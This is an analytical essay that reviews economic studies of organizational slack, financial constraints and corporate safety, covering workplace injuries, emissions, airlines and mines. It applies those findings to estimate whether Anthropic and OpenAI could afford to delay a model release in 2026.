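Mousa and Chowdhury (2014), in *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, repeated the test on all US companies publicly traded between 1993 and 2011. They used company accounts and fixed effects, a method that essentially compares each company with itself in other years and removes changes that affect all companies at once. This controls for lasting differences between companies, such as better managers, that might otherwise explain why some innovate more. The relationship between financial slack and R&D spending had a similar shape to the one Nohria and Gulati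 found, including during economic downturns.

R&D spending is an imperfect measure of innovation, though, because it shows what a company puts into research, not what comes out. It also uses up cash, so heavy research spending may itself leave a company with little slack at the end of the year. That could explain part of the relationship between slack and R&D spending.

Chiu and Liaw (2009), in *Organizational slack*, found the opposite curve among 529 high-tech companies in Taiwan between 1997 and 2005. Companies with either little or a lot of slack could do better than those in the middle, depending on their strategy and the type of slack. This does not directly contradict Nohria and Gulati, who measured innovation rather than company performance, since a company can innovate a great deal without making money. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a moderate amount of slack is best.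 Suzuki argues that if slack helps in some ways and harms in others, a curve could result, but it isn't clear why it should peak in the middle rather than dip there.

### Slack and financial performance

Studies of financial performance are more favorable to slack. *Slack Resources and Firm Performance* (Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues, 2004) combined 80 samples from 66 studies, with a total sample size of 54,249. Companies with more slack performed better on average, whether the slack was unabsorbed, absorbed or potential. For potential slack, the relationship was stronger in studies that accounted for industry performance.

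It is less clear that slack caused the better results. Money takes time to affect results, so Daniel and colleagues expected studies that used slack from earlier years to find a stronger relationship than studies that used slack from the same year. For absorbed and potential slack, the relationship was not stronger. Companies may instead accumulate slack because they are profitable. If so, a lab's large reserves could reflect past success and be weak evidence of what its leaders are free to do now.

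Most of this research covers publicly traded companies, whereas OpenAI is private and Anthropic was private until November 2026. *Slack Resources and the Performance of Privately Held Firms* (George, 2005) followed 900 private companies over time and found that different forms of slack had different effects on performance. George concluded that explaining the results required two ideas: spare resources help a company adapt, and a shortage can force it to use what it has more carefully. *Slack resources, firm performance, and the institutional context* (Vanacker, Collewaert and Zahra, 2017) examined 162,633 private companies in 26 European countries. Financial slack improved their performance, but each extra amount helped less than the one before. This resembles the levelling off that Lewis thinks may explain the innovation results.

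Outliers are a problem here too. *Organizational Slack And Performance* reports that measures of slack vary widely between companies, and that the relationship between unabsorbed slack and return on assets became curved, and consistent from year to year, once the researchers removed outliers. Removing outliers makes sense for describing typical companies, but a company that loses billions of dollars a year while raising tens of billions is an outlier by almost any standard, so the remaining sample is less likely to resemble a frontier lab.

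A later meta-analysis by Carnes and colleagues (2018), *How Competitive Action Mediates the Resource Slack - Performance Relationship*, found that slack affects performance partly through the competitive moves a company makes.

### Companies that look short of money

Potential slack is the hardest type to see, because it depends on what investors and lenders would do if asked. Economists have studied its opposite, financial constraints, meaning difficulty in raising outside money. In *Do Measures of Financial Constraints Measure Financial Constraints?*, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016) tested the standard ways of identifying constrained companies and concluded that they do not work.

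Their definition turns on how quickly capital becomes more expensive as a company raises more of it. If p is the price of one more dollar for a company that already has k dollars of capital, then

**degree of constraint = (dp/dk) × (k/p)**

This is roughly the percentage increase in the price of capital for each 1 percent increase in the amount. If a lab with $10 billion of capital raises another $1 billion and the return investors demand rises from 10 to 10.1 percent, the figure is about 0.1 and the lab is hardly constrained. If the return rises to 15 percent instead, the figure is about 5. At the extreme, nobody will provide money at any price.

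Outsiders cannot observe this price curve, so researchers rely on substitutes. Some treat a company as constrained if it has never paid a dividend or has no credit rating. Others use one of three indices. The most cited, the Kaplan-Zingales index, came out of a dispute about 49 companies that paid little or no dividend. Three economists had argued in 1988 that such companies were constrained, because their investment rose and fell closely with their cash flow. Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales then read the companies' annual reports and found signs of trouble paying for desired investments in only 15 percent of company-years. Other researchers later turned these judgments into a formula based on five accounting figures, including debt and cash, and applied it far beyond those 49 companies.

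The Whited-Wu index comes from a mathematical model of investment and uses figures such as size, debt and sales growth. The Hadlock-Pierce index uses only size and age:

**score = −0.737 × size + 0.043 × size² − 0.040 × age**

Size is the logarithm of the company's assets in millions of 2004 dollars, with assets capped at $4.5 billion, and age is the number of years it has been listed, capped at 37. A higher score means more constrained. A newly listed lab with $50 billion in assets would score about −3.16, because assets above the cap don't count. A company with $500 million in assets and ten years on the stock market would score about −3.32, so the index would rate the lab as more constrained.

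Researchers using any of the three indices usually label the top third of companies each year as constrained. This assumes that money is as hard to raise in a boom as in a crash.

Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist looked for situations where a constrained company would behave differently from an unconstrained one. Their 2013 working paper covers 10,112 US public companies from 1989 to 2011 and, for comparison, 160,920 private ones from 2001 to 2011. It uses three tests, two of which remain in the published article.

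One test of whether companies are financially constrained uses increases in state corporate taxes. American companies can deduct interest from their taxable income, so a higher tax makes debt more attractive, and companies that can borrow easily should borrow more. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared companies in states that raised the tax with companies in neighboring states that did not, so that a regional recession would affect both groups. The average public company increased its long-term debt by 1.3 percent of its assets. The same figure for the average private company was 0.4 percent, too small to distinguish from chance, though the largest private companies borrowed about as readily as public ones.

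Another test, which appears only in the working paper, uses 88 changes in state taxes on banks. When a state raises these taxes, lending there becomes less profitable, so banks lend less. An unconstrained company can find money elsewhere, but a constrained one has to reduce its debt.

Between 1989 and 2012, US public companies raised money by issuing shares and paid 48.4 percent of it back to shareholders within the same year, as dividends or share buybacks. A company that expected trouble raising money would be unlikely to do this.

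| Test | Public companies labeled constrained | Private companies | Public companies with low credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they borrow more when corporate tax rises? | Yes, by 1.2 to 2.1 percent of assets | Only the largest do | No |
| Does their debt fall when bank taxes rise? | No | Yes, mainly at smaller companies | Yes |
| Do they pay out money from new shares? | Yes | No, they cut dividends | No |

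Companies labeled constrained by any of the five measures behaved in every test as if they were not. After a tax rise, their extra borrowing equaled 19 to 38 percent of a year's capital spending. Small private companies and those with low credit ratings did behave as if they were constrained, so the tests can evidently detect real constraints.

Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist think most of the measures identify companies in a growth phase. Companies without a credit rating, for example, grew their sales by an average of 27.7 percent a year, against 11.7 percent for rated ones, and spent more than three times as much on R&D relative to their assets. They had money to grow and got more when they needed it. Microsoft paid no dividend until 2003, but few people would say it was short of funds before then.

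Like the companies in this group, a frontier lab is young, grows fast, spends heavily on research and pays no dividend. An analyst who took those features as signs that a lab was desperate for money would repeat the mistake. The result for private companies is not a reliable guide to labs either, because the private companies that looked constrained were mainly small, while a frontier lab can ask investors for tens of billions of dollars.

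The corporate tax test leaves out years in which a company made a loss, because a tax deduction is worth little without profits. This limits its use for labs, which have often lost money. The tests are also better at ruling out constraints than at proving them, because a company may have good reasons not to borrow after a tax rise even if banks would lend to it. For this reason, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist say their tests cannot be turned into a new measure of constraint.

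### Proposed replacements

Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Financial Constraints from Production Data*, accept this criticism of the old measures and propose a new one. They assume that companies want to maximize profit, and that a company which uses less labor, equipment and materials than would be most profitable does so because it cannot pay for more. The size of the constraint is the profitability it gives up. In the simplest version,

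**constraint = (revenue ÷ cost at a more profitable comparable company) − (revenue ÷ cost at this company)**

with both calculated at this company's prices. If a comparable manufacturer earns €1.20 for each euro of cost and this one earns €1.05, the constraint is 0.15. The full method also adjusts for differences in productivity that do not appear in the accounts, such as better technology.

Cherchye and colleagues applied the method to more than 120,000 manufacturers in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Spain from 2005 to 2015. They checked the results against a survey of some of the companies about their access to finance. Companies that had recently had a loan application rejected, or had needed a loan but felt discouraged from applying, scored higher on the new measure. Companies that complained of weak demand, regulation or fierce competition did not, which suggests that the measure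 specifically picks up financing problems. Average financing constraints rose sharply in the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 and peaked in 2011 and 2012, during the European debt crisis. The new measure had a correlation of only 6 to 23 percent with the three older indices.

This is a more convincing measure for European manufacturers, but it would work badly for frontier labs. There are too few labs to compare, and the method's central assumption is a bigger problem. If a lab's leaders held back a profitable model for more safety testing, they would be giving up revenue by choice, but the method would record a financial constraint.

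Another approach is to read what companies say about themselves, as Kaplan and Zingales did. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist mention a later version in which three economists used a computer to search the annual reports of nearly every US public company from 1997 to 2009 for statements that the company had recently delayed an investment. A similar search could find useful facts in Anthropic's filings. But it is circular as a test of necessity, because it relies on the company's own description of its position, which is what the outsider is trying to check.

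### From averages to a single lab

All of these studies estimate averages, which can hide large differences between companies. If companies labeled constrained increased their debt by an average of 2 percent of assets after a tax rise, each may have increased it by 2 percent, or two-thirds may have increased it by 3 percent while the rest could not borrow at all. In the second case the label is still a poor guide, but a third of the companies really were constrained. The tax study cannot show which group a particular company belongs to, and the survey of 264 departments cannot show whether a particular lab has passed the point where more slack stops helping.

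Averages still help us decide how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist's results suggest that companies that can raise money easily are about as likely to pay no dividend or have no credit rating as companies that cannot, so the likelihood ratio for either sign is close to 1.

The reasoning behind the tests, unlike the averages, can be applied to a single lab. Suppose a lab sells $10 billion of new shares, $2 billion of them to a contested investor, and spends $3 billion in the same year buying back shares from its employees. Its leaders would struggle to argue that they needed the contested investor's $2 billion unless they could show that the buyback was necessary to keep key researchers.

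## Whether companies with more money behave more safely

People who say that a rich AI lab could have afforded more caution usually assume that companies spend some of their spare money on safety. Economists have tested this assumption at factories, mines and airlines, where accidents leave records. Most of these economists find that extra money makes companies somewhat safer on average. The main exception is money from rising demand for a company's own product. This exception matters for AI labs because much of their wealth comes from demand for AI.

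### Social ratings and profits

Waddock and Graves (1997), in *The Corporate Social Performance-Financial Performance Link*, compared the profits of large American companies with their social scores from an independent firm, which rated every company in the S&P 500 on eight attributes, including employee relations and the environment. Companies with better financial results later earned higher social scores, and companies with higher scores later earned better financial results. This is the pattern that would be expected if slack funds good conduct and good conduct raises profits. Waddock and Graves concluded that both were true and called the result a "virtuous circle".

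The data can't rule out the simpler explanation that a competent chief executive may raise profits one year and improve working conditions the next, without either change causing the other. The scores are also broad, so a company could raise its score by treating its neighbors well while its machinery stayed as dangerous as before.

To test whether having more money makes companies safer, economists look for events that changed some companies' finances for reasons unrelated to how much their leaders cared about safety. These events approximate the ideal experiment, which nobody can run on real companies, of giving money at random to one of two identical companies and seeing which becomes safer.

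Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman (2012), in *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness*, studied companies during the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when high share prices made it easier to raise money. Companies that had been short of money before the bubble temporarily improved their social scores relative to those that had not. This is better evidence that money matters, but it depends on identifying which companies were short of money, and the usual measures do that badly. A bubble also changes more than the supply of money, since leaders who expect rapid growth may spend more freely on everything.

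Cheng, Hong and colleagues (2023) found that social spending also depends on how closely shareholders oversee managers. Their paper, *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?*, compared companies where shareholders narrowly passed proposals to strengthen their oversight with companies where such proposals narrowly failed. Social scores grew more slowly where the proposals passed. Some good conduct therefore seems to come from managers spending shareholders' money on causes the managers like, much as Jensen's theory predicts. If safety work at a lab depends on its leaders' preferences in this way, it could shrink when investors gain more control, even if the lab grows richer.

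### Injuries at work

Injuries are a more direct measure of safety than ratings. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. They expected safety to suffer when money was short because the benefits of investing in safety arrive slowly and are hard to measure. A company that needs cash this year may put off replacing old equipment even if the replacement would eventually pay for itself.

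They studied three events that changed the cash flow of some companies much more than others:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due at that time.
- Oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, then fell sharply. This changed how much cash oil producers could pass on to their other businesses.

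For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Affected workplaces | Estimated effect on injury rate | Effect scaled to a large change in cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | Those whose owners had foreign profits | Down about 2% | 8.7% | The size of the windfall is a guess from past profits |
| Credit freeze | Those whose owners had large debts due within a year | Up about 3% | 11.9% | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
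| Oil prices | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | Down about 3% for a 2.7-fold price rise | 8.4% | Only 19 affected companies |

Cohn and Wardlaw emphasize the scaled figures, which show the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow, equal to 14.6 percent of a company's assets. That change is several times larger than the one caused by the tax holiday or the credit freeze, so the smaller figures are closer to what happened. Each test has flaws, but each event affected different companies, so the flaws could explain the results only if they produced the same pattern three times by coincidence.

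Cash balances were a poor guide to safety. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years. Cash-rich companies may have other traits that make them safer. Debt still predicted injuries in the same comparison. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries were 5.6 percent higher the following year. This is another reason to count a lab's debts as well as its cash.

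### Toxic emissions

Pollution, unlike workplace injuries, mostly hurts people outside the company. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied toxic releases by publicly traded American companies from 1990 to 2014. They examined three sources of money, the first of which was the 2004 tax holiday. The second was a rise in the value of a company's real estate, which let it borrow more against the property. The third was large inflows into mutual funds that held the company's shares, which raised its share price for a while and let it sell new shares on better terms. In all three cases, companies with more money released fewer toxic chemicals. The reductions ranged from 8 to 18 percent and averaged about 14 percent.

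Xu and Kim also estimate the harm to the public when companies are short of money. Such companies cut their spending on pollution control by 14 percent, or $7.14 million a year for an average company in the sample. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that each dollar cut from this spending does $60 of harm to the public, so the average company's cut would do about $428 million of harm. This is a rough calculation, because it applies an average from one federal law to a wide range of chemicals.

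Even companies that were short of money had some choice about where to pollute. They moved money to plants in areas with poor air quality, where regulators monitored them more closely and fines were more likely, and cut pollution control elsewhere. Financial constraints also had a stronger effect on pollution where enforcement was weak. A company that can find money for pollution control at one plant but not at another is setting priorities, so its lack of money only partly explains the pollution at the neglected plant.

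Xu and Kim's findings are not fully independent of Cohn and Wardlaw's because both rely partly on the 2004 tax holiday. So does *Access to Finance and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Rusinova and Wernicke, 2016), which found that companies' finances affect their social spending. If companies with foreign profits were improving their conduct around 2004 for some other reason, all three studies would overstate how much money improves conduct. *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance* (Gong and Wang, 2023) avoids this problem by using state laws that made lending safer for creditors. Companies that could borrow more easily as a result reduced their toxic emissions.

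A 2025 working paper by Hu, Hu and colleagues also supports the link, though it covers governments instead of companies. They found that after a large restructuring of Chinese local government debt in 2015, air quality improved more in cities that had carried heavier debts, and those cities became more likely to close coal-fired power plants.

Pressure on executives can increase pollution even when money is not short. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied states whose courts made it harder for executives to leave for a competitor. Toxic emissions rose at companies based there, especially where the chief executive was at high risk of dismissal, and the increase coincided with better financial results. Chief executives who can't easily move to another company may cut corners to keep their jobs. Leaders of AI labs probably have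 plenty of other offers, so this pressure may be weaker for them.

### Airline accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. An airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) had 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size.

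No outside event changed these airlines' profits, so the design is weaker than those above. Rose did find a stronger link when comparing each airline with itself in other years, so the link is unlikely to be explained by some airlines having managers who were good at both profits and safety. But a badly handled merger, for example, could still hurt both at once.

Rose found the link between profits and accidents mainly at smaller airlines. There was no clear effect at the largest, perhaps because regulators watched them more closely or because they could raise money more easily. If close regulation kept large airlines safe in bad years, a lightly regulated AI lab might behave more like a small airline. If easy access to money kept them safe, a lab that investors are eager to fund might behave more like a large one, and a little more money would make little difference to its safety.

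Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) later found a different pattern at 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit target, and each 10 percent deviation in either direction lowered the likelihood of an accident by 7 percent. Madsen thinks people take more risks to reach a goal that is within reach, often without realizing it. If so, a lab about to hit a revenue target may be less careful than one that has already missed it, even though the second lab has less money.

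### When demand brings the money

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that more money can go along with less safety. They studied American mines that produced 16 metals between 1983 and 2015. World markets set the prices of these metals, so a price rise was a windfall that no single mine had caused.

In their model, a higher price affects accidents in three ways:

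**change in accidents = effect of higher output + effect of less training + effect of better equipment**

Higher output makes accidents more likely because miners work harder and move into more dangerous ground. Training takes workers away from production, which costs more when metal is worth more, so mines train less and accidents increase. Better equipment reduces accidents, and a mine with more money can more easily pay for it. The net effect could be more accidents or fewer.

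In practice, when the price of a mine's metal rose by 1 percent, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15 percent, so a 20 percent price rise would raise the injury rate by about 3 percent. Inspectors also found 0.13 percent more safety violations for each 1 percent rise in price. New hires explain only part of the increase in injuries, because injuries rose among experienced workers too.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of money from the effect of demand. Many mines belong to companies that also mine other metals. If the price of gold rises, a company can spend some of the profit at its copper mine, even though copper is worth no more than before. Injuries fell at mines whose owners earned more from other metals in this way. When demand rose for a mine's own metal, the incentive to produce more outweighed the safety benefit of the extra money.

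### Safer on average, but free?

Even if money makes companies safer on average, that doesn't show whether a particular company was free to be safer. Suppose a bakery, a sawmill and a foundry each have a dangerous machine that a $1 million guard would make safe, and each receives a $10 million windfall. The bakery had no cash and no bank would lend to it, so it couldn't buy the guard until now. The sawmill could have bought one last year, but its owners wanted a dividend, and with the windfall they are willing to pay for both. The foundry has been rich for years and still doesn't buy the guard.

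The windfall made two of the three companies safer, but only the bakery had been unable to act before. The foundry had also been able to act, and the money had no effect on it. The average effect measures how companies respond to money, and a company may fail to respond because it already had enough.

These studies therefore make it more believable that a company short of cash found safety harder to pay for. They are less useful for judging a rich company's conduct, because they predict only a modest improvement when a company has plenty of money. A 14 percent cut in toxic releases still leaves 86 percent in place. Companies with money to spare can thus be expected to behave badly at times, and bad conduct is only weak evidence that a company lacked money.

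A company's total wealth can be a poor guide to how much its managers think they can spend on safety. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. BP was one of the largest oil companies in the world and could easily have paid for a valve, but the refinery's managers may have felt that their own budget left no room for it. The same could be true of a testing team at a rich lab, but the lab's chief executive can change the team's budget.

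Better evidence of freedom comes from companies that became safer without receiving any money. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied mines after a disaster at another mine in the same state. In the second year afterward, productivity fell by 11 percent and accident rates fell by 18 to 80 percent, depending on the type of accident. The disaster gave these mines no new funds, but it made future accidents more costly to them, probably through stricter enforcement, and they were able to accept lower output. Many of them could presumably have done so earlier. But other mines in the state slowed down at the same time, so the result is weaker evidence on whether one mine could have slowed down alone.

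### Whether this carries over to AI labs

There are too few frontier labs to repeat these tests on them, so any conclusion about labs depends on how closely they resemble the companies above.

Safety testing at an AI lab resembles workplace safety in that its benefits are slow to arrive and hard to measure, so a lab short of money may be tempted to cut it. A richer lab can hire more testers and give them more chips. Xu and Kim found that money mattered most where enforcement was weak, and rules for AI models are newer and less settled than rules for chemical plants. Spare money could therefore make more difference to safety at a lab than at a chemical company.

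One objection is that the harms from AI fall mostly on outsiders. A company pays for part of its workers' injuries through higher wages and lost production, and Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate the cost to the company at $98,924 per injury. A lab whose model helps a criminal steal from strangers may pay nothing. Xu and Kim's results weaken this objection, because toxic emissions also hurt outsiders and companies still reduced them when they had more money. However, those companies were weighing the cost of pollution control against possible legal liability. Even a rich lab has less reason to spend money on safety if it expects no lawsuits, fines or lost customers, unless its leaders care about preventing harm for its own sake.

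A more serious objection is that delaying a model mainly hurts a lab by weakening its market position. A lab that waits three months may lose customers to a rival, whereas a factory can buy a machine guard without losing any. The mining results are the closest comparison, since the boom that makes a lab rich also makes each month of delay more expensive. Suppose rising demand increases a lab's usable slack from $2 billion to $10 billion, while the cost of a month's delay rises from $300 million to $2 billion. The lab can now afford the delay more easily, with $8 billion left over instead of $1.7 billion. But the delay costs almost seven times as much, so the lab's leaders have more reason to avoid it and may become less careful.

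The problem may be worse for labs than for mines. A mine that slows down can still sell its ore later, perhaps at a lower price, but a lab that slows down may lose customers who don't come back.

This objection applies more to delaying a release than to other kinds of caution. Money can pay for more testers, outside reviewers and computing for safety experiments, none of which requires a delay. The studies of injuries and emissions therefore make it hard to believe a rich lab that says it couldn't afford a larger safety team, but they are much weaker evidence against one that says it couldn't delay a release.

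The labs' wealth is also recent, and some of it comes with conditions. New money takes time to improve safety. A lab that raises $10 billion in March may not have a larger testing team by June, because it first has to hire and train people. That would excuse limited testing in June, but not a refusal to postpone a release, since postponing requires no new staff.

The conditions attached to a company's funding can also make it less safe. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more say over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety then gets worse, and attributes this to the lenders' pressure to cut costs.

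A lab whose investors pay in installments could face pressure to release on schedule. Money a lab already holds without conditions gives its leaders more room to be careful than a larger sum they still have to earn.

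## Cash, runway and commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic could probably have delayed a new model for three months and still paid everything due over the following year. OpenAI probably could not have done so without cutting spending or raising more money. Both conclusions come from applying the affordability test to published and leaked figures. The estimate for OpenAI is much rougher because the company is private and publishes no full accounts.

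### How reliable the figures are

The best source on either lab is the S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 and 10. An S-1 must include audited annual accounts, and investors can sue over serious misstatements, so Anthropic had strong reasons to get its numbers right.

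The figures for 2026 are a little less reliable than the annual accounts. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited. Anthropic also warned on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the information "is not complete and may be changed". A week later, it raised its stated commitment to Google's cloud service from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion.

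Leaked figures are harder to check, but Anthropic's leaked third-quarter figures can be compared with its official ones. Media reports in October put its quarterly revenue at $16.8 billion (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*), within 1 percent of the $16.956 billion Anthropic later disclosed. The leaked adjusted operating margin was less accurate. Bloomberg put it at 11 percent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), but the official figure was 15 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). One quarter at one lab is weak evidence, but it makes sense to trust leaked revenue more than leaked profit, because companies have more freedom in how they define "adjusted" profit.

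Forecasts are the weakest evidence of what a lab could afford, but the best evidence of what its leaders believed when they made a decision.

### Anthropic's cash

Published figures for Anthropic's cash vary. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, apparently the balance at the end of June, where the accounts in the October filing stopped. Mowshowitz gives $131 billion "on hand", which could reflect a later date or a broader definition.

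*Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, breaks down the September 30 balance from the November amendment. Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in total. It could also borrow $14.8 billion through a credit line. Nolan's figure of $146.6 billion for "liquidity" includes this unborrowed money.

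Before fees, Anthropic received about $91.6 billion from its initial public offering on November 20 and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. Together with the September balance, this comes to almost $250 billion. But the new money was still potential slack in September, so it cannot count as cash in hand for a decision made then.

Anthropic has spent little of what investors gave it. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion in total, so about 93 percent of that was still on hand. Williams notes that among non-bank companies, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June.

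Tully reports that Anthropic's operations also generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets, which left about $3.45 billion. Because it was not burning cash, it has no runway to calculate.

The balance rose by about $10 billion between June and September, but operations generated only about $2.7 billion. Most of the other $7 billion presumably came from investors or lenders. A rising balance is therefore weak evidence that a lab can fund itself from its operations.

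### Why a loss is not a burn

An AI lab's loss, which headlines often report, can be far larger or smaller than the cash it used. Anthropic's third-quarter results differed widely across four measures.

| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Net result | −23.3 |
| Operating result | −0.6 |
| Adjusted operating result | +2.5 |
| Cash from operations | about +2.7 |

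Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, the notes became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as an expense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) puts the expense from these notes and similar instruments at $21.9 billion, none of which required a cash payment from Anthropic.

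The operating loss of $567 million excludes the notes but still includes costs that used no cash. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Removing only the donation charges would turn the loss into an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The adjusted figure also excludes share-based pay.

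A lab's loss can also be smaller than its cash burn. Suppose a lab buys $8 billion of chips that it expects to use for four years. It records a cost of $2 billion a year, but it may pay the whole $8 billion in the first month. This could soon matter at Anthropic, since Tully reports that the company has begun to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting everything. Its small capital spending in early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to its future spending.

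### OpenAI's runway

According to press accounts, OpenAI held $73 billion in cash and securities at the end of March 2026 and burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter. At that rate, the money would last nearly five years. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Dividing the March balance by that loss gives less than two years, but an operating loss is not the same as cash burn.

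A better estimate uses The Information's forecast that OpenAI will burn $45 billion in 2026. If OpenAI burned $3.7 billion of that by March, it would burn $41.3 billion in the remaining nine months, an average of $13.8 billion a quarter. Equipment purchases or advance payments could explain why this average is higher than the third-quarter loss.

| Quarterly figure | Billions of dollars | How long $73 billion lasts | Money runs out |
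|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter burn | 3.7 | 4.9 years | Early 2031 |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating loss | 10.9 | 1.7 years | Late 2027 |
| Average burn implied for April to December | 13.8 | 1.3 years | Mid-2027 |

The bottom row is the most useful because it uses cash and reflects the faster spending. All three rows exclude any money OpenAI raised after March.

Under the same forecast, with an even burn and no new money, OpenAI would have had about $45 billion at the end of September and $32 billion at the end of December. The burn was probably not even, since spending sped up in the second half. If OpenAI burned $8 billion in the second quarter, $13 billion in the third and $20 billion in the fourth, it would have had $52 billion at the end of September. But at $20 billion a quarter, that balance would last only about eight months.

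An observer could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had years of runway in April 2026 but months in November. The claim that the lab had no choice is therefore much weaker for a decision made in April than for one made in November.

### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

Anthropic is not burning cash, but it has signed large contracts for computing. Published totals range from $518 billion to about $900 billion, apparently because they include different contracts and are as of different dates.

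The lowest total, $518 billion, comes from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which relays a Reuters account of a confidential draft prospectus. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a somewhat higher figure on the day of the public filing. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts listed in the S-1, and Mowshowitz put all computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion on November 2. It raised the total to $900.9 billion on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

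| Total, in billions of dollars | What it covers |
|---|---|
| At least 518 | Planned spending over a decade with six partners |
| Up to 567 | Planned spending on computing |
| 630 | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
| About 800 | Computing commitments in the October filing |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| 900.9 | The same, updated on November 10 |

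The last total is the best one to use because it is the most recent and has the widest coverage. But it leaves out some likely costs, including computing deals without a fixed price, which Anthropic estimates could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

Anthropic cannot cancel most of these contracts. Tully reports that 70 percent of the $630 billion is non-cancellable, which comes to $441 billion. EconoTimes reports that about $213.8 billion of the wider $895.4 billion total is in deals that Anthropic has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, is presumably firm.

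A company can make a firm commitment before any payment is due. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) explains that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. If a data center opens six months late, the payments for it should start later too.

The payment schedule matters more for the affordability test than the total does:

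- $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026.
- About $381 billion more is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $117 billion a year.
- Almost all of the remaining $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, or about $30 billion a year.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $18 billion a year. Even the first year's payments of $70.7 billion are almost four times that, although some of the money may pay for equipment that Anthropic will use for several years.

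Outsiders know much less about OpenAI's contracts. Altman wrote in November 2025 that the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Spread evenly, that would be $175 billion a year. Adding the burn above to the $10 billion in quarterly revenue that The Next Web reports suggests that OpenAI is spending about $95 billion a year. Much of the $1.4 trillion must therefore fall due later or not be binding, but no public schedule like Anthropic's shows how much.

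### The cost of a three-month delay

Suppose that on September 30, 2026, each lab had a new flagship model ready and considered holding it back for three months of extra safety testing. Neither lab has published an estimate of what this would cost, so the figures here rest on assumptions:

- The new model would raise revenue by 20 percent, and the lab loses that increase for one quarter.
- A tenth of existing revenue goes to rivals and does not come back within the year.
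- The lab saves nothing on computing when sales fall, because it has already promised to pay for the capacity.

If R is a lab's quarterly revenue, then

**cost of delay = (0.2 × R) + (0.1 × 4 × R) = 0.6 × R**

With quarterly revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would lose about $10 billion. OpenAI, with $10 billion, would lose about $6 billion.

The calculation of usable slack covers twelve months and assumes each lab's revenue stays at its third-quarter level. It uses Anthropic's actual balance and the estimated $45 billion for OpenAI. The minimum reserve is three months of expected spending.

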